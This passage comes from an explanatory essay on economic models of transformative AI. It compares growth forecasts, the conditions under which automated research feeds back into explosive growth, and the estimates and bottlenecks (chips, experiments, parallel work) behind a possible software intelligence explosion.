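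*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes a higher value, 0.5, and notes that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. A value above 1 would remove the bottleneck, but Jones's evidence on computers makes that hard to believe for the economy as a whole.

The blog Bayesian Investor objects that σ stops mattering once AI and robots can do everything people do. In the worked example, s would be 1 and no human task would be left to limit output. The blog forecasts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In the newest version of Jones's faster forecast that the blog discusses, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

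Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke with the historical pattern about a decade ago, when developers moved from single-task systems to ones whose learning transfers between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which may be too early to show the effect. This is a fair criticism of any forecast based on seventy years of history. But the blog's date for capable robots is an extrapolation too, mostly from AI's rapid progress on mental tasks. Bayesian Investor also expects limits such as energy to replace human labour as weak links, and an energy shortage could hold back an automated economy much as a shortage of people could.

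Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, lists several limitations of the model. In the model, research improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. The model has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow quickly with investment. Its settings come from a period before modern AI. Coey adds that people and machines often share a task, so better AI could speed up the tasks people keep.

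The point about bottlenecks is probably the strongest, because the incentive to automate the remaining tasks would be enormous. In the worked example, automated tasks become free, so all spending goes to the tasks that remain, and anyone who could automate one of those would have a huge market. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success. Jones notes that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, even though everyone knew how valuable they would be.

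Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to σ, but Jones and Tonetti's results suggest that the pace of automation matters at least as much. They use σ = 0.3 for both speeds of automation, and the outcomes range from 2.5 percent growth in 2075 to a growth explosion around 2060.

### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that make workers and researchers more productive but never fully replace them. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person without supervision, and companies can create more agents by adding computing power. Sytsma simulated both worlds many times, varying uncertain inputs such as how many agents a given amount of computing power can run.

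Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. The average is higher than the median because growth took off in some simulations, leaving Agent World's economy several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. In about 2 percent of simulations, Tool World grew faster because Agent World had inefficient agents and too little computing power.

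The gap in growth between Agent World and Tool World was largest when AI agents made up at least 90 percent of researchers. In those cases, Agent World's annual growth rate was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045. At 90 percent, there are nine agents for every human researcher, so the research workforce is ten times as large as the human workforce alone. The larger gap might therefore come more from the number of agents than from the small share of humans.

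These simulations compare levels of autonomy and don't test whether AI has to be unified. Sytsma describes Tool World's systems as narrow and associates Agent World with AGI, but in the model the two worlds differ in whether AI assists people or replaces them, and in whether companies can copy it. A thousand kinds of specialised agent should therefore produce the same growth as one general kind, provided they could work alone and covered the same jobs.

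The simulations also don't test whether people would be a bottleneck. Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as limited by the growth of the human population. The simulations estimate how much that limit would reduce output if it existed. Real specialised systems don't always have this limit. A driverless taxi replaces a driver, so it doesn't fit the definition of Tool World, but it's far too narrow for Agent World.

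### Fifteen percent growth by 2030

Korinek and colleagues describe faster growth over the next few years than any of the other economists. In a paper published by the Anthropic Institute, they set out three scenarios for the US economy without assigning them probabilities.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
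| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does by itself | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In these scenarios, AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs. That work makes up about 62 percent of employment, so in the extreme scenario AI does almost half of it.

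In the extreme case, AI does about half of cognitive work, a little over twice as efficiently as before, and GDP rises by 32 percent. This is surprisingly large compared with Jones and Tonetti's calculation, in which unlimited output of all cognitive work raised GDP by only 19 percent. The higher σ of 0.5 explains part of the difference. Some of the workers AI replaces also find other jobs, although unemployment reaches 11.9 percent because many can't do so quickly.

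Investment accounts for even more of the rise in GDP. AI makes capital more profitable, so investors build more of it, and by 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI, while TFP is only 13 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. Their reason is that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance globally and build within a year or two. If capital responds a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP rises by 21 percent instead of 32 percent.

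Wages move as the weak-link argument predicts. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in occupations that AI doesn't affect, such as construction and personal care, is 34 percent higher because those workers have become scarce relative to everything else.

Automated research contributes almost nothing to the 15 percent. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, partly because research still needs physical work and partly because new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues regard their estimate of research's contribution as a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research could speed up further automation. The extreme scenario is therefore an example of the breadth claim more than the research-first claim, although it shows that AI can produce very fast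 growth for a time without doing any physical work.

The 15.4 percent is growth in a single year when AI is spreading very quickly. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, AI did about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, so its share would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. The share couldn't keep growing that fast, and once AI had taken over most cognitive work, further fast economic growth would have to come from robots or new technology.

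### Why the forecasts differ

Charles Jones is an author of both the forecast of 2.5 percent growth by 2075 and the scenario with 15.4 percent growth by 2030, so the disagreement can't simply be between economists who believe in weak links and people who don't.

The biggest difference is how quickly AI takes over tasks. At the slower of Jones and Tonetti's speeds, machines initially take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the basis for their faster speed, the rate is about 4 percent. In the extreme scenario, it works out to 8 to 9 percent, five times the rate in American business since 1950 and about twice the rate in the computer industry.

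Moll and Imas doubt that anything like the extreme scenario will happen soon. They are responding to forecasts common among people who work in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could raise economic growth to 10–15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent or more within a decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

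Moll and Imas think such rates need too many things to happen at once, whereas growth of 4 to 5 percent requires much less. The worked example shows roughly how much harder the higher rates are to reach. Suppose growth without AI would be 2 percent a year, and automation must provide the rest for fifteen years. The table shows the share of all tasks that AI would have to be doing, in unlimited quantity, by the end of that period.

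| Average growth for 15 years | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 18% | 32% | 24% | 60% |
| 10% | 43% | 68% | 55% | 93% |
| 30% | 84% | 97% | 92% | 99.98% |

AI could leave most tasks to people and still produce 4.7 percent growth, except perhaps in the last column. AI that does a great deal of office work and little else could achieve this. For 30 percent growth, AI would have to do nearly everything under any of these assumptions, which agrees with Davidson's view that such growth would require AI to replace workers in most jobs.

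At 10 percent, the answer depends mostly on what happens to the people AI replaces. If they move to other work, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the share AI must do from 43 to 55 percent. If they stay idle, the same change raises it from 68 to 93 percent. How much σ matters therefore depends partly on how well and how soon displaced office workers could become nurses and builders.

Moll and Imas are right that 10 percent annual growth for fifteen years is a demanding forecast, but a shorter burst needs fewer conditions. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, annual growth passes 15 percent because adoption is very rapid and investors build capital almost as rapidly, without any explosion in technology. Moll and Imas would probably lose their bet against growth that fast if such a year occurred.

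*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the public. In every group, the median respondent expected large advances in AI by 2030 but expected the US economy to grow only about 2.5 percent a year.

The fifteen-year table leaves out two things that could make fast growth easier to reach. More capital would raise output in the tasks machines already do, and automated research could make people more productive at the tasks they still do.

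## How automated research could feed back into growth

Research can raise output even in jobs that people keep. A better drug lets a nurse cure more patients, and better seed lets a farmer grow more wheat. AI that does research might speed up growth without automating most jobs, which is the research-first claim. But a better seed raises output only once, so growth will keep accelerating only if the results of research lead to more research.

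In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out how much AI would have to automate for growth to become explosive. Their model has several feedback loops.

### A technology that improves itself

Imagine AI software that does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let S be its efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers of a given quality each chip can run. When S doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers. But the next improvement is also harder to find, and β measures how much harder. The growth rate of S is therefore proportional to

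S ÷ S^β = S^(1−β)

If β is below 1, the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

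In the first row, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, ending in what economists call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real technology to become infinitely good. The equation might still describe a long stretch of progress before something it leaves out, such as a physical limit, becomes important. Ord also shows that the singularity depends on the exact form of the equation. If the growth rate rose with the logarithm of S, growth would be faster than any exponential, but S would never become infinite. The predicted date of a singularity is therefore less reliable than the predicted acceleration before it.

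If AI does only a share f of the research tasks and people do the rest, Davidson and colleagues assume that 1 percent more AI labour adds f percent to total research effort. Growth in S is then proportional to S^(f−β), which is explosive if f is greater than β. If β is 0.5, explosive growth would require AI to do more than half of the tasks.

Economists estimate β by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast its research workforce has grown. Trammell and Korinek report that the chip industry's research workforce grew a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which implies a β of 0.2. Measured this way, β also reflects that two researchers rarely achieve twice as much as one.

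### Software and chips

The amount of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips. Improving either chips or software can therefore increase the AI labour available to improve the other. AlphaChip, an AI tool that helps lay out the chips that run Google's AI, is a small real example of this.

If AI labour rises by 1 percent, research effort on software rises by f_S percent, where f_S is the share of software research tasks that AI does. That is enough to make software f_S/β_S percent better before the growing difficulty of research brings progress back to its old pace. In the same way, chips become f_H/β_H percent better, where H stands for hardware. Both gains increase AI labour, so they add up. If they total more than 1 percent, each round of gains is bigger than the last, and growth explodes.

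Two loops that would each die out alone can therefore sustain each other. If β_S is 1 and AI does half of all software research, the software loop returns half of each gain. If AI also does 12 percent of chip research, the chip loop returns 0.12/0.2, or 60 percent. Together they return 110 percent, which is enough to keep both going.

### Spending the extra output on more chips

AI labour also produces goods and services, and the people who sell them can spend some of the income on more chips. This loop runs through the whole economy, so its strength depends on f_Y, the share of production tasks that AI does.

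Labour accounts for a share 1−α of output, where α is capital's share of income. One percent more AI labour therefore raises output by (1−α)f_Y percent at first. Some of the extra output is then invested in machines and buildings, which raise output further, until the total increase reaches f_Y percent. If spending on chips keeps pace with output, the number of chips also rises by f_Y percent.

Finally, AI can do research in other fields, such as farming and medicine. With f_A for AI's share of those research tasks and β_A for how fast their ideas get harder to find, this research raises general productivity by f_A/β_A percent. Reinvestment magnifies the effect on output to f_A/((1−α)β_A) percent. Adding up all four ways in which a gain can come back gives the condition for explosive growth:

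f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of production tasks AI does | Varies by case |
| f_S, f_H, f_A | Share of research tasks AI does in software, chips and all other fields | Varies by case |
| β_S | How fast software research gets harder | About 1 |
| β_H | How fast chip research gets harder | 0.2 |
| β_A | How fast other research gets harder | 3.1 |
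| α | Capital's share of income | About 0.4 |

The value of α comes from an earlier set of slides, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* With these values, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1

### How much automation would be enough

The thresholds are surprisingly low, provided some of the automation is in chip research.

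| Where AI does the work | Sum, if AI does a share f | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every sector equally | 7.54f | 13% |
| Software and chip research only | 6f | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | 100%, exactly on the borderline |
| Production only | f | 100%, exactly on the borderline |
| Other research only | 0.54f | Not possible |

A task in chip research counts five times as much as a task in production and about nine times as much as one in other research. Chip research counts for more because its progress has slowed so little relative to the effort put into it.

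In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the economy's steady growth rate. The effect of automation is small at first and then rises steeply. A feedback loop that returns half of each gain eventually doubles the original gain, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. A loop that returns nine tenths multiplies the original gain by ten.

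The β_H value of 0.2 may be too low. Trammell and Korinek point out that it is right only if chip research has had no help from other industries. If better optics and materials contributed to past progress in chips, extra chip researchers would achieve less than 0.2 implies. With β_H at 1, the threshold for automation in every sector would rise from 13 to 28 percent, and no amount of automation in chip research alone would be enough for an explosion.

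The uncertainty in the software figure matters more for the research-first claim, because full automation of software research sits exactly on the borderline. The slides' estimate from Stockfish, a chess program, implies a β_S of about 1.2, while their estimate from other software implies about 0.8. Fully automated software research would fizzle out at the first value and explode at the second.

A little automation elsewhere makes the result less fragile. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else, the sum is

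0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33

Even with the Stockfish value, it would be 1.15. About three quarters of the contribution from outside software comes from the 5 percent of chip research. In a simple simulation of this case, Davidson and colleagues find a singularity within six years. The condition alone doesn't show how long an explosion would take, and they warn in their column that an economy just over the threshold might need many decades.

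Better AI also affects the rest of the economy through the 5 percent. In the equations on the slides, software and chips raise output only through AI labour in production or other research. If AI did 17 percent of software and chip research and nothing else, AI would improve without limit while output grew as before.

The six-year figure also depends on how long gains take to feed back through the loops. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that a singularity requires it to shrink rapidly towards zero. Improved software can be used almost immediately, but a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. Chip research has the greatest weight in the condition, but its loop is probably one of the slowest.

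### Automating production compared with automating research

Trammell and Korinek expect automated production to raise growth more reliably than automated research. If machines can build more machines without people, the number of machines grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve, and explosively if it does.

Natural resources would slow this less than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5 percent and note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to Earth. If land and other resources had a fixed 5 percent share, full automation would raise capital's share from about a third to 95 percent. Output would then grow about 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times today. Growth would be very fast, but exponential rather than explosive.

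Automating research has a weaker effect in the economy as a whole because ideas there quickly get harder to find, with a β of about 3. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating all research raises the long-run pace of technological progress only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Progress could surge before settling at that pace. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers now. The chips' total capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

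The two papers agree more than their headlines suggest. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, growth is explosive when a sum exceeds 1. Automating all production brings the sum to exactly 1, which gives steady exponential growth, so automating any research as well makes growth explosive. Automating all research outside software and chips gives only 0.54 on its own. Davidson and colleagues get low thresholds because they treat chips as a separate field, with a β one-fifteenth of the one for research in general. Trammell and Korinek cite similar figures for chips and software, and accept that growth could become explosive for this reason even if production always needed people.

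Davidson and colleagues also cite work by Ekerdt and Wu that makes general research look more promising. As a larger share of the population has gone into research, the average researcher has become less able, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. AI companies could avoid this problem by running many copies of their most capable model. Correcting for the decline in ability lowers β from about 3 to about 1.7. Automating all research outside software and chips would then be just about enough on its own to meet Davidson and colleagues' condition.

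### When more researchers don't produce more research

All these calculations assume that AI researchers stay useful however many are added. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. A robot factory's productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, would let more engineers work at once, but somebody has to develop those tools first.

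How automated research affects growth therefore depends on how quickly methods for dividing up and recombining research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they lag behind the number of researchers but still improve faster than technology in general, growth explodes more slowly. If they improve more slowly than technology in general, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these outcomes is likely. The agents that turned the human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checked one show that large teams can work well on a problem that splits into thousands of separate statements, but much research doesn't split so neatly.

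Adding more researchers may also fail to make up for a lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip. Reducing the computing power a weak AI researcher needs increases its work per chip but not the share of tasks it can do.

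Ord draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same gap and sees these models as something of a lower bound on what might happen. Because S measures efficiency, he argues, the models describe a "labour explosion", in which AI workers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Real AI developers could also work on intelligence, and would whenever it offered the better return. His conclusion seems right for the software loop alone, but it doesn't remove the need for chip factories, physical experiments or people in the rest of the economy.

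Companies also have to want to do the research. An inventor earns extra profit only until a rival invents something better, so faster research can make each invention less rewarding. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose between combining similar ideas and combining very different ones. Combining very different ideas fails more often but leads to bigger advances. Under some conditions, a moderate amount of AI encourages companies to try more of these difficult combinations. With more AI, the threat of being overtaken pushes them back towards small, quick improvements. Growth may still rise because the improvements come more often, but in some of the simulations it eventually falls.

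Bazzichi and colleagues also cite evidence that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics they study has narrowed by nearly 5 percent. This is consistent with a shift towards safer research, although scientists who adopt AI may differ from those who don't in other ways. The effect would probably be weaker inside a single AI company that uses its own improvements, since it doesn't need a patent to benefit from them.

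### Whether the AI has to be general

Like the models of production, the condition for explosive growth doesn't depend on whether the AI is unified, so it doesn't support the unity claim. If one system lays out chips, another simulates them and a third writes code to test them, f_H is the same as if one general agent did all three jobs.

Breadth also matters differently here than in the models of production. Automating 20 percent of chip research would add as much to the sum as automating all production, although far fewer people work in chip research. AI could therefore pass the threshold while covering only a tiny fraction of the economy's tasks, as long as those tasks were in fields where progress slows only a little.

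But the equations do contain a less obvious assumption about generality, because they use a single S for all AI labour. This means an improvement in software helps the AI that designs chips, the AI that makes goods and the AI that studies crops equally. That is realistic for a more efficient way to run neural networks, which thousands of specialised systems could share, but less so for a better method of arranging components on a chip, which doesn't help a system that diagnoses crop diseases. Specialised systems could satisfy the condition only if they shared enough underlying technology.

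Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from the "broad" ones the rest of the economy needs. They suggest that AI's narrow capabilities might improve rapidly and its broad ones only slowly, in which case the software loop could accelerate for some time with little effect on output. They estimate that even this loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

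### The race between AI labour and automation

The low thresholds also depend on there being no weak links. In Davidson and colleagues' main model, σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. This means that more work by AI can always make up for less work by people, which is hard to believe given the previous section's evidence on computers.

Suppose AI takes over 13 percent of production tasks, at first doing as much of each as people did, and AI labour then grows a thousandfold. With σ = 1, the effect is the same as having 2.5 times as much labour across the economy, and more AI would keep adding to it. With σ = 0.5 and all other workers staying in their current tasks, the effect is the same as having only 15 percent more labour, and further AI adds almost nothing.

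Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" in their column. Each f in the condition measures how much a sector's effective labour rises when AI labour rises by 1 percent. With σ = 1, f always equals the share of tasks that AI does. With σ = 0.5, f starts at 13 percent but falls to 1.5 percent once AI labour has grown tenfold. The sum in the condition then drops from 1 to about 0.11, which ends the explosion almost immediately.

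Automating more tasks pushes the sum back up. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode with weak links if automation advances fast enough. The table uses the condition to give a rough estimate of how fast that is. It shows the share of tasks AI would have to do to keep the sum at 1 as AI labour grows, assuming that σ is 0.5 in every sector and that the people AI replaces move to the remaining tasks.

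| Growth in AI labour | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|
| None yet | 13% |
| 10-fold | 33% |
| 100-fold | 60% |
| 1,000-fold | 83% |
| 10,000-fold | 94% |

AI labour could grow very quickly. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year. If the computing needed to run AI fell as fast, AI labour would grow roughly tenfold a year, and each row of the table would be one more year. In the first year, AI would have to take over about 22 percent of the tasks people still did. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the rate is only 8 to 9 percent.

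That comparison is somewhat too demanding. It ignores the output that the spread of automation adds directly. And if the loops weakened, AI labour would grow more slowly, so automation could spread more slowly and still keep up. Even so, if tasks are poor substitutes, 13 percent is only enough to start an explosion, and AI would have to do nearly all tasks for it to last.

This largely restores the breadth claim for the economy as a whole. Suppose again that AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labour in 5 percent of production would raise output by only about 5 percent, or 11 percent if the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Research effort in other fields would face the same limit. Software could improve very quickly while most people noticed little change in their incomes. Moll and Imas similarly argue that fast growth requires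 people to keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting their spending to things it can't yet provide.

The research-first claim still holds in a narrower form. Weak links between human and AI tasks can't slow software research once AI does all of it, although shortages of computing power for experiments might. The 5 percent elsewhere would no longer add much to the software loop. After AI labour had grown tenfold, the sum would have fallen from 1.33 to about 1.03, and whether software kept accelerating would depend almost entirely on whether β_S is above or below 1.

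If AI progress did keep accelerating, the effect on growth would depend on how quickly better AI could do other kinds of work. Advances that let robots wire houses and care for patients could automate tasks fast enough to keep the remaining human work from holding back growth. If the advances mainly made existing AI cheaper to run, they would increase AI labour without automating new tasks, and the remaining human work would limit output more than before.

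## Whether AI research alone can keep accelerating

AI research is the narrow field whose automation is most likely to be enough to set off accelerating progress, because the AI it produces can do the next round of research. Perhaps a few hundred thousand people worldwide do AI software research, so AI could take over the whole field and leave nearly all other jobs to people. But in the previous section's calculation, automating all software research only just reached the borderline for explosive growth, and that calculation left out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

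### The software-only loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case for a feedback loop driven by software improvements alone. They suppose that AI can do everything human AI researchers do, while the number of chips stays fixed. As in the previous section's model, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.

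In their toy example, an AI researcher doubles its efficiency by writing two papers in two months, so it can now do the work of two. If the next doubling requires three papers, it takes a month and a half, and progress keeps speeding up as long as that pattern continues. If it requires six papers, it takes three months, and progress fizzles out.

The borderline is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Forethought expresses this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If extra researchers never duplicate each other's work, r is 1/β.

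Software can still improve a lot if the feedback loop slows down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes software about 30 times as good in under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Progress would probably also jump at the start. The chips that train a leading model could afterwards run enough copies of it to match millions of top researchers within a few years. Forethought roughly guesses that software might then double every month or two, compared with every six months in 2025. This jump could happen whatever the value of r, which determines whether progress keeps speeding up afterwards.

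### Whether software has outpaced research effort

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubled twice while research effort doubled once, r would be 2. Most figures in the table come from Epoch AI analyses that Forethought compiled. The figure for language models is an estimate by Ho and Whitfill, quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

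| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, which is the main evidence that the loop could sustain itself. Forethought argues that these estimates are too low because they measure how much less computing a task needs and mostly miss new abilities, which have mattered more. Including new abilities, it estimates that r is about 1 to 4.

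In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate what would happen if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation. If nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

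The supply of chips was growing throughout the period these estimates cover, which makes them less reliable. If some of the improvement in software came from running more and larger experiments, dividing it by the growth in researchers overstates the researchers' contribution. For a fixed supply of chips, Forethought lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) draw on Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and conclude that r is around 1, possibly slightly higher. They give the software loop about a 50 percent chance of accelerating by itself. The chance rises to about 75 percent if AI also improves chip designs, and to about 90 percent if robots also build chip factories.

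### Experiments need chips

Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they have to train a model with it, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and most of the rest to experiments. AI systems doing this research would also need chips to run on, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide it between running these systems and running experiments.

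The elasticity of substitution σ gives a way to calculate how much this could matter. Here it measures how easily extra thinking makes up for a shortage of experiments. Let L be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimenting, both equal to 1 today. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

R = (½·L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Now suppose AI makes thinking unlimited and E stays at 1. When σ is below 1, the term with L in it shrinks to zero, which leaves

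R = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.7, this is 2 to the power 2.33, or about 5, so unlimited AI researchers would raise the pace of research only about fivefold. Getting close to that limit takes an enormous number of researchers. Ten times as much thinking raises the pace 2.4-fold, a hundred times as much 3.7-fold, and a thousand times as much 4.5-fold.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ and also depends on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, which would suggest a weight of about a third for thinking.

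| σ | Thinking has a weight of one third | Equal weights | Thinking has a weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 5 times | 13 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times | 512 times | Nearly 20,000 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

A fivefold pace wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Suppose software now gets twice as good every six months and β is 1. If progress started at five times today's pace, the first doubling would take 1.7 months, the second 3.5, the third 7 and the fourth 14. After a year, software would be about eight times as good, compared with four times if today's pace had continued. From then on, progress would be slower than it is now.

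Forethought guesses at a similar initial jump, from a doubling every six months to one every month or two, which is a three- to sixfold speed-up. It disagrees with sceptics mostly about whether the ceiling would then rise.

The ceiling would rise if better software reduced the computing each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. E then grows along with L, and the limit on chips no longer stops the loop. AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, stopping failed runs early and choosing better ideas to test. They could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.

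But small experiments may be a poor guide to which methods work in the largest models. If the models that matter keep getting bigger, and useful experiments have to grow with them, cheaper training doesn't increase the number of useful experiments, so E and the ceiling stay the same.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes some evidence that scale matters in this way. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on changes that help more at larger scales. Researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale as chips made it affordable, which they could not keep doing with a fixed stock of chips.

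### Why estimates of σ disagree

Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for AI research, and 0.7 is only an example. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the price of computing relative to researchers' pay. They reasoned that if companies buy many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper, the two are good substitutes. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, their estimates range from zero, where extra researchers are useless without extra chips, to values at which one can easily replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

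Part of the disagreement is about what to count as an experiment. Suppose a company has ten times as many chips as before, but its largest model also takes ten times as much computing to train. The company can do ten times as much experimenting measured by total computing, but it can't run any more tests at the scale of its largest model than before. The two measures lead to very different conclusions about how much its researchers relied on extra experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-only explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they have to.

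Other models use a value of σ from the wider economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes 0.61 from a model by Epoch AI and considers a range from 0 to 0.83. Applied to thinking and experiments with equal weights, 0.61 would give a ceiling of about 3, and 0.83 would give about 30. But the paper uses σ for substitution between research tasks, some done by AI and some by people, and a value that is right for those tasks could be badly wrong for substitution between thinking and experiments.

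### Limits on working in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, a million researchers can't necessarily do in a day what a thousand do in three years. Trammell gives two reasons why AI research in particular is hard to divide up. The first is that experiments take time. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, and researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment. If an experiment takes a month and each builds on the last, a line of research can complete only twelve a year, however many people work on it. More chips allow more lines of research at once, but only faster chips or better methods speed up each line.

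Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. If each run could be shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

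Trammell's other reason is that a large group of researchers has to coordinate, which means avoiding repeated work, learning from one another's results and combining what they find. AI should be much better than people at some of this, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but not an unlimited one.

Copies of one model also tend to think alike. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This is an extra reason to use a mix of different models for research instead of one unified system.

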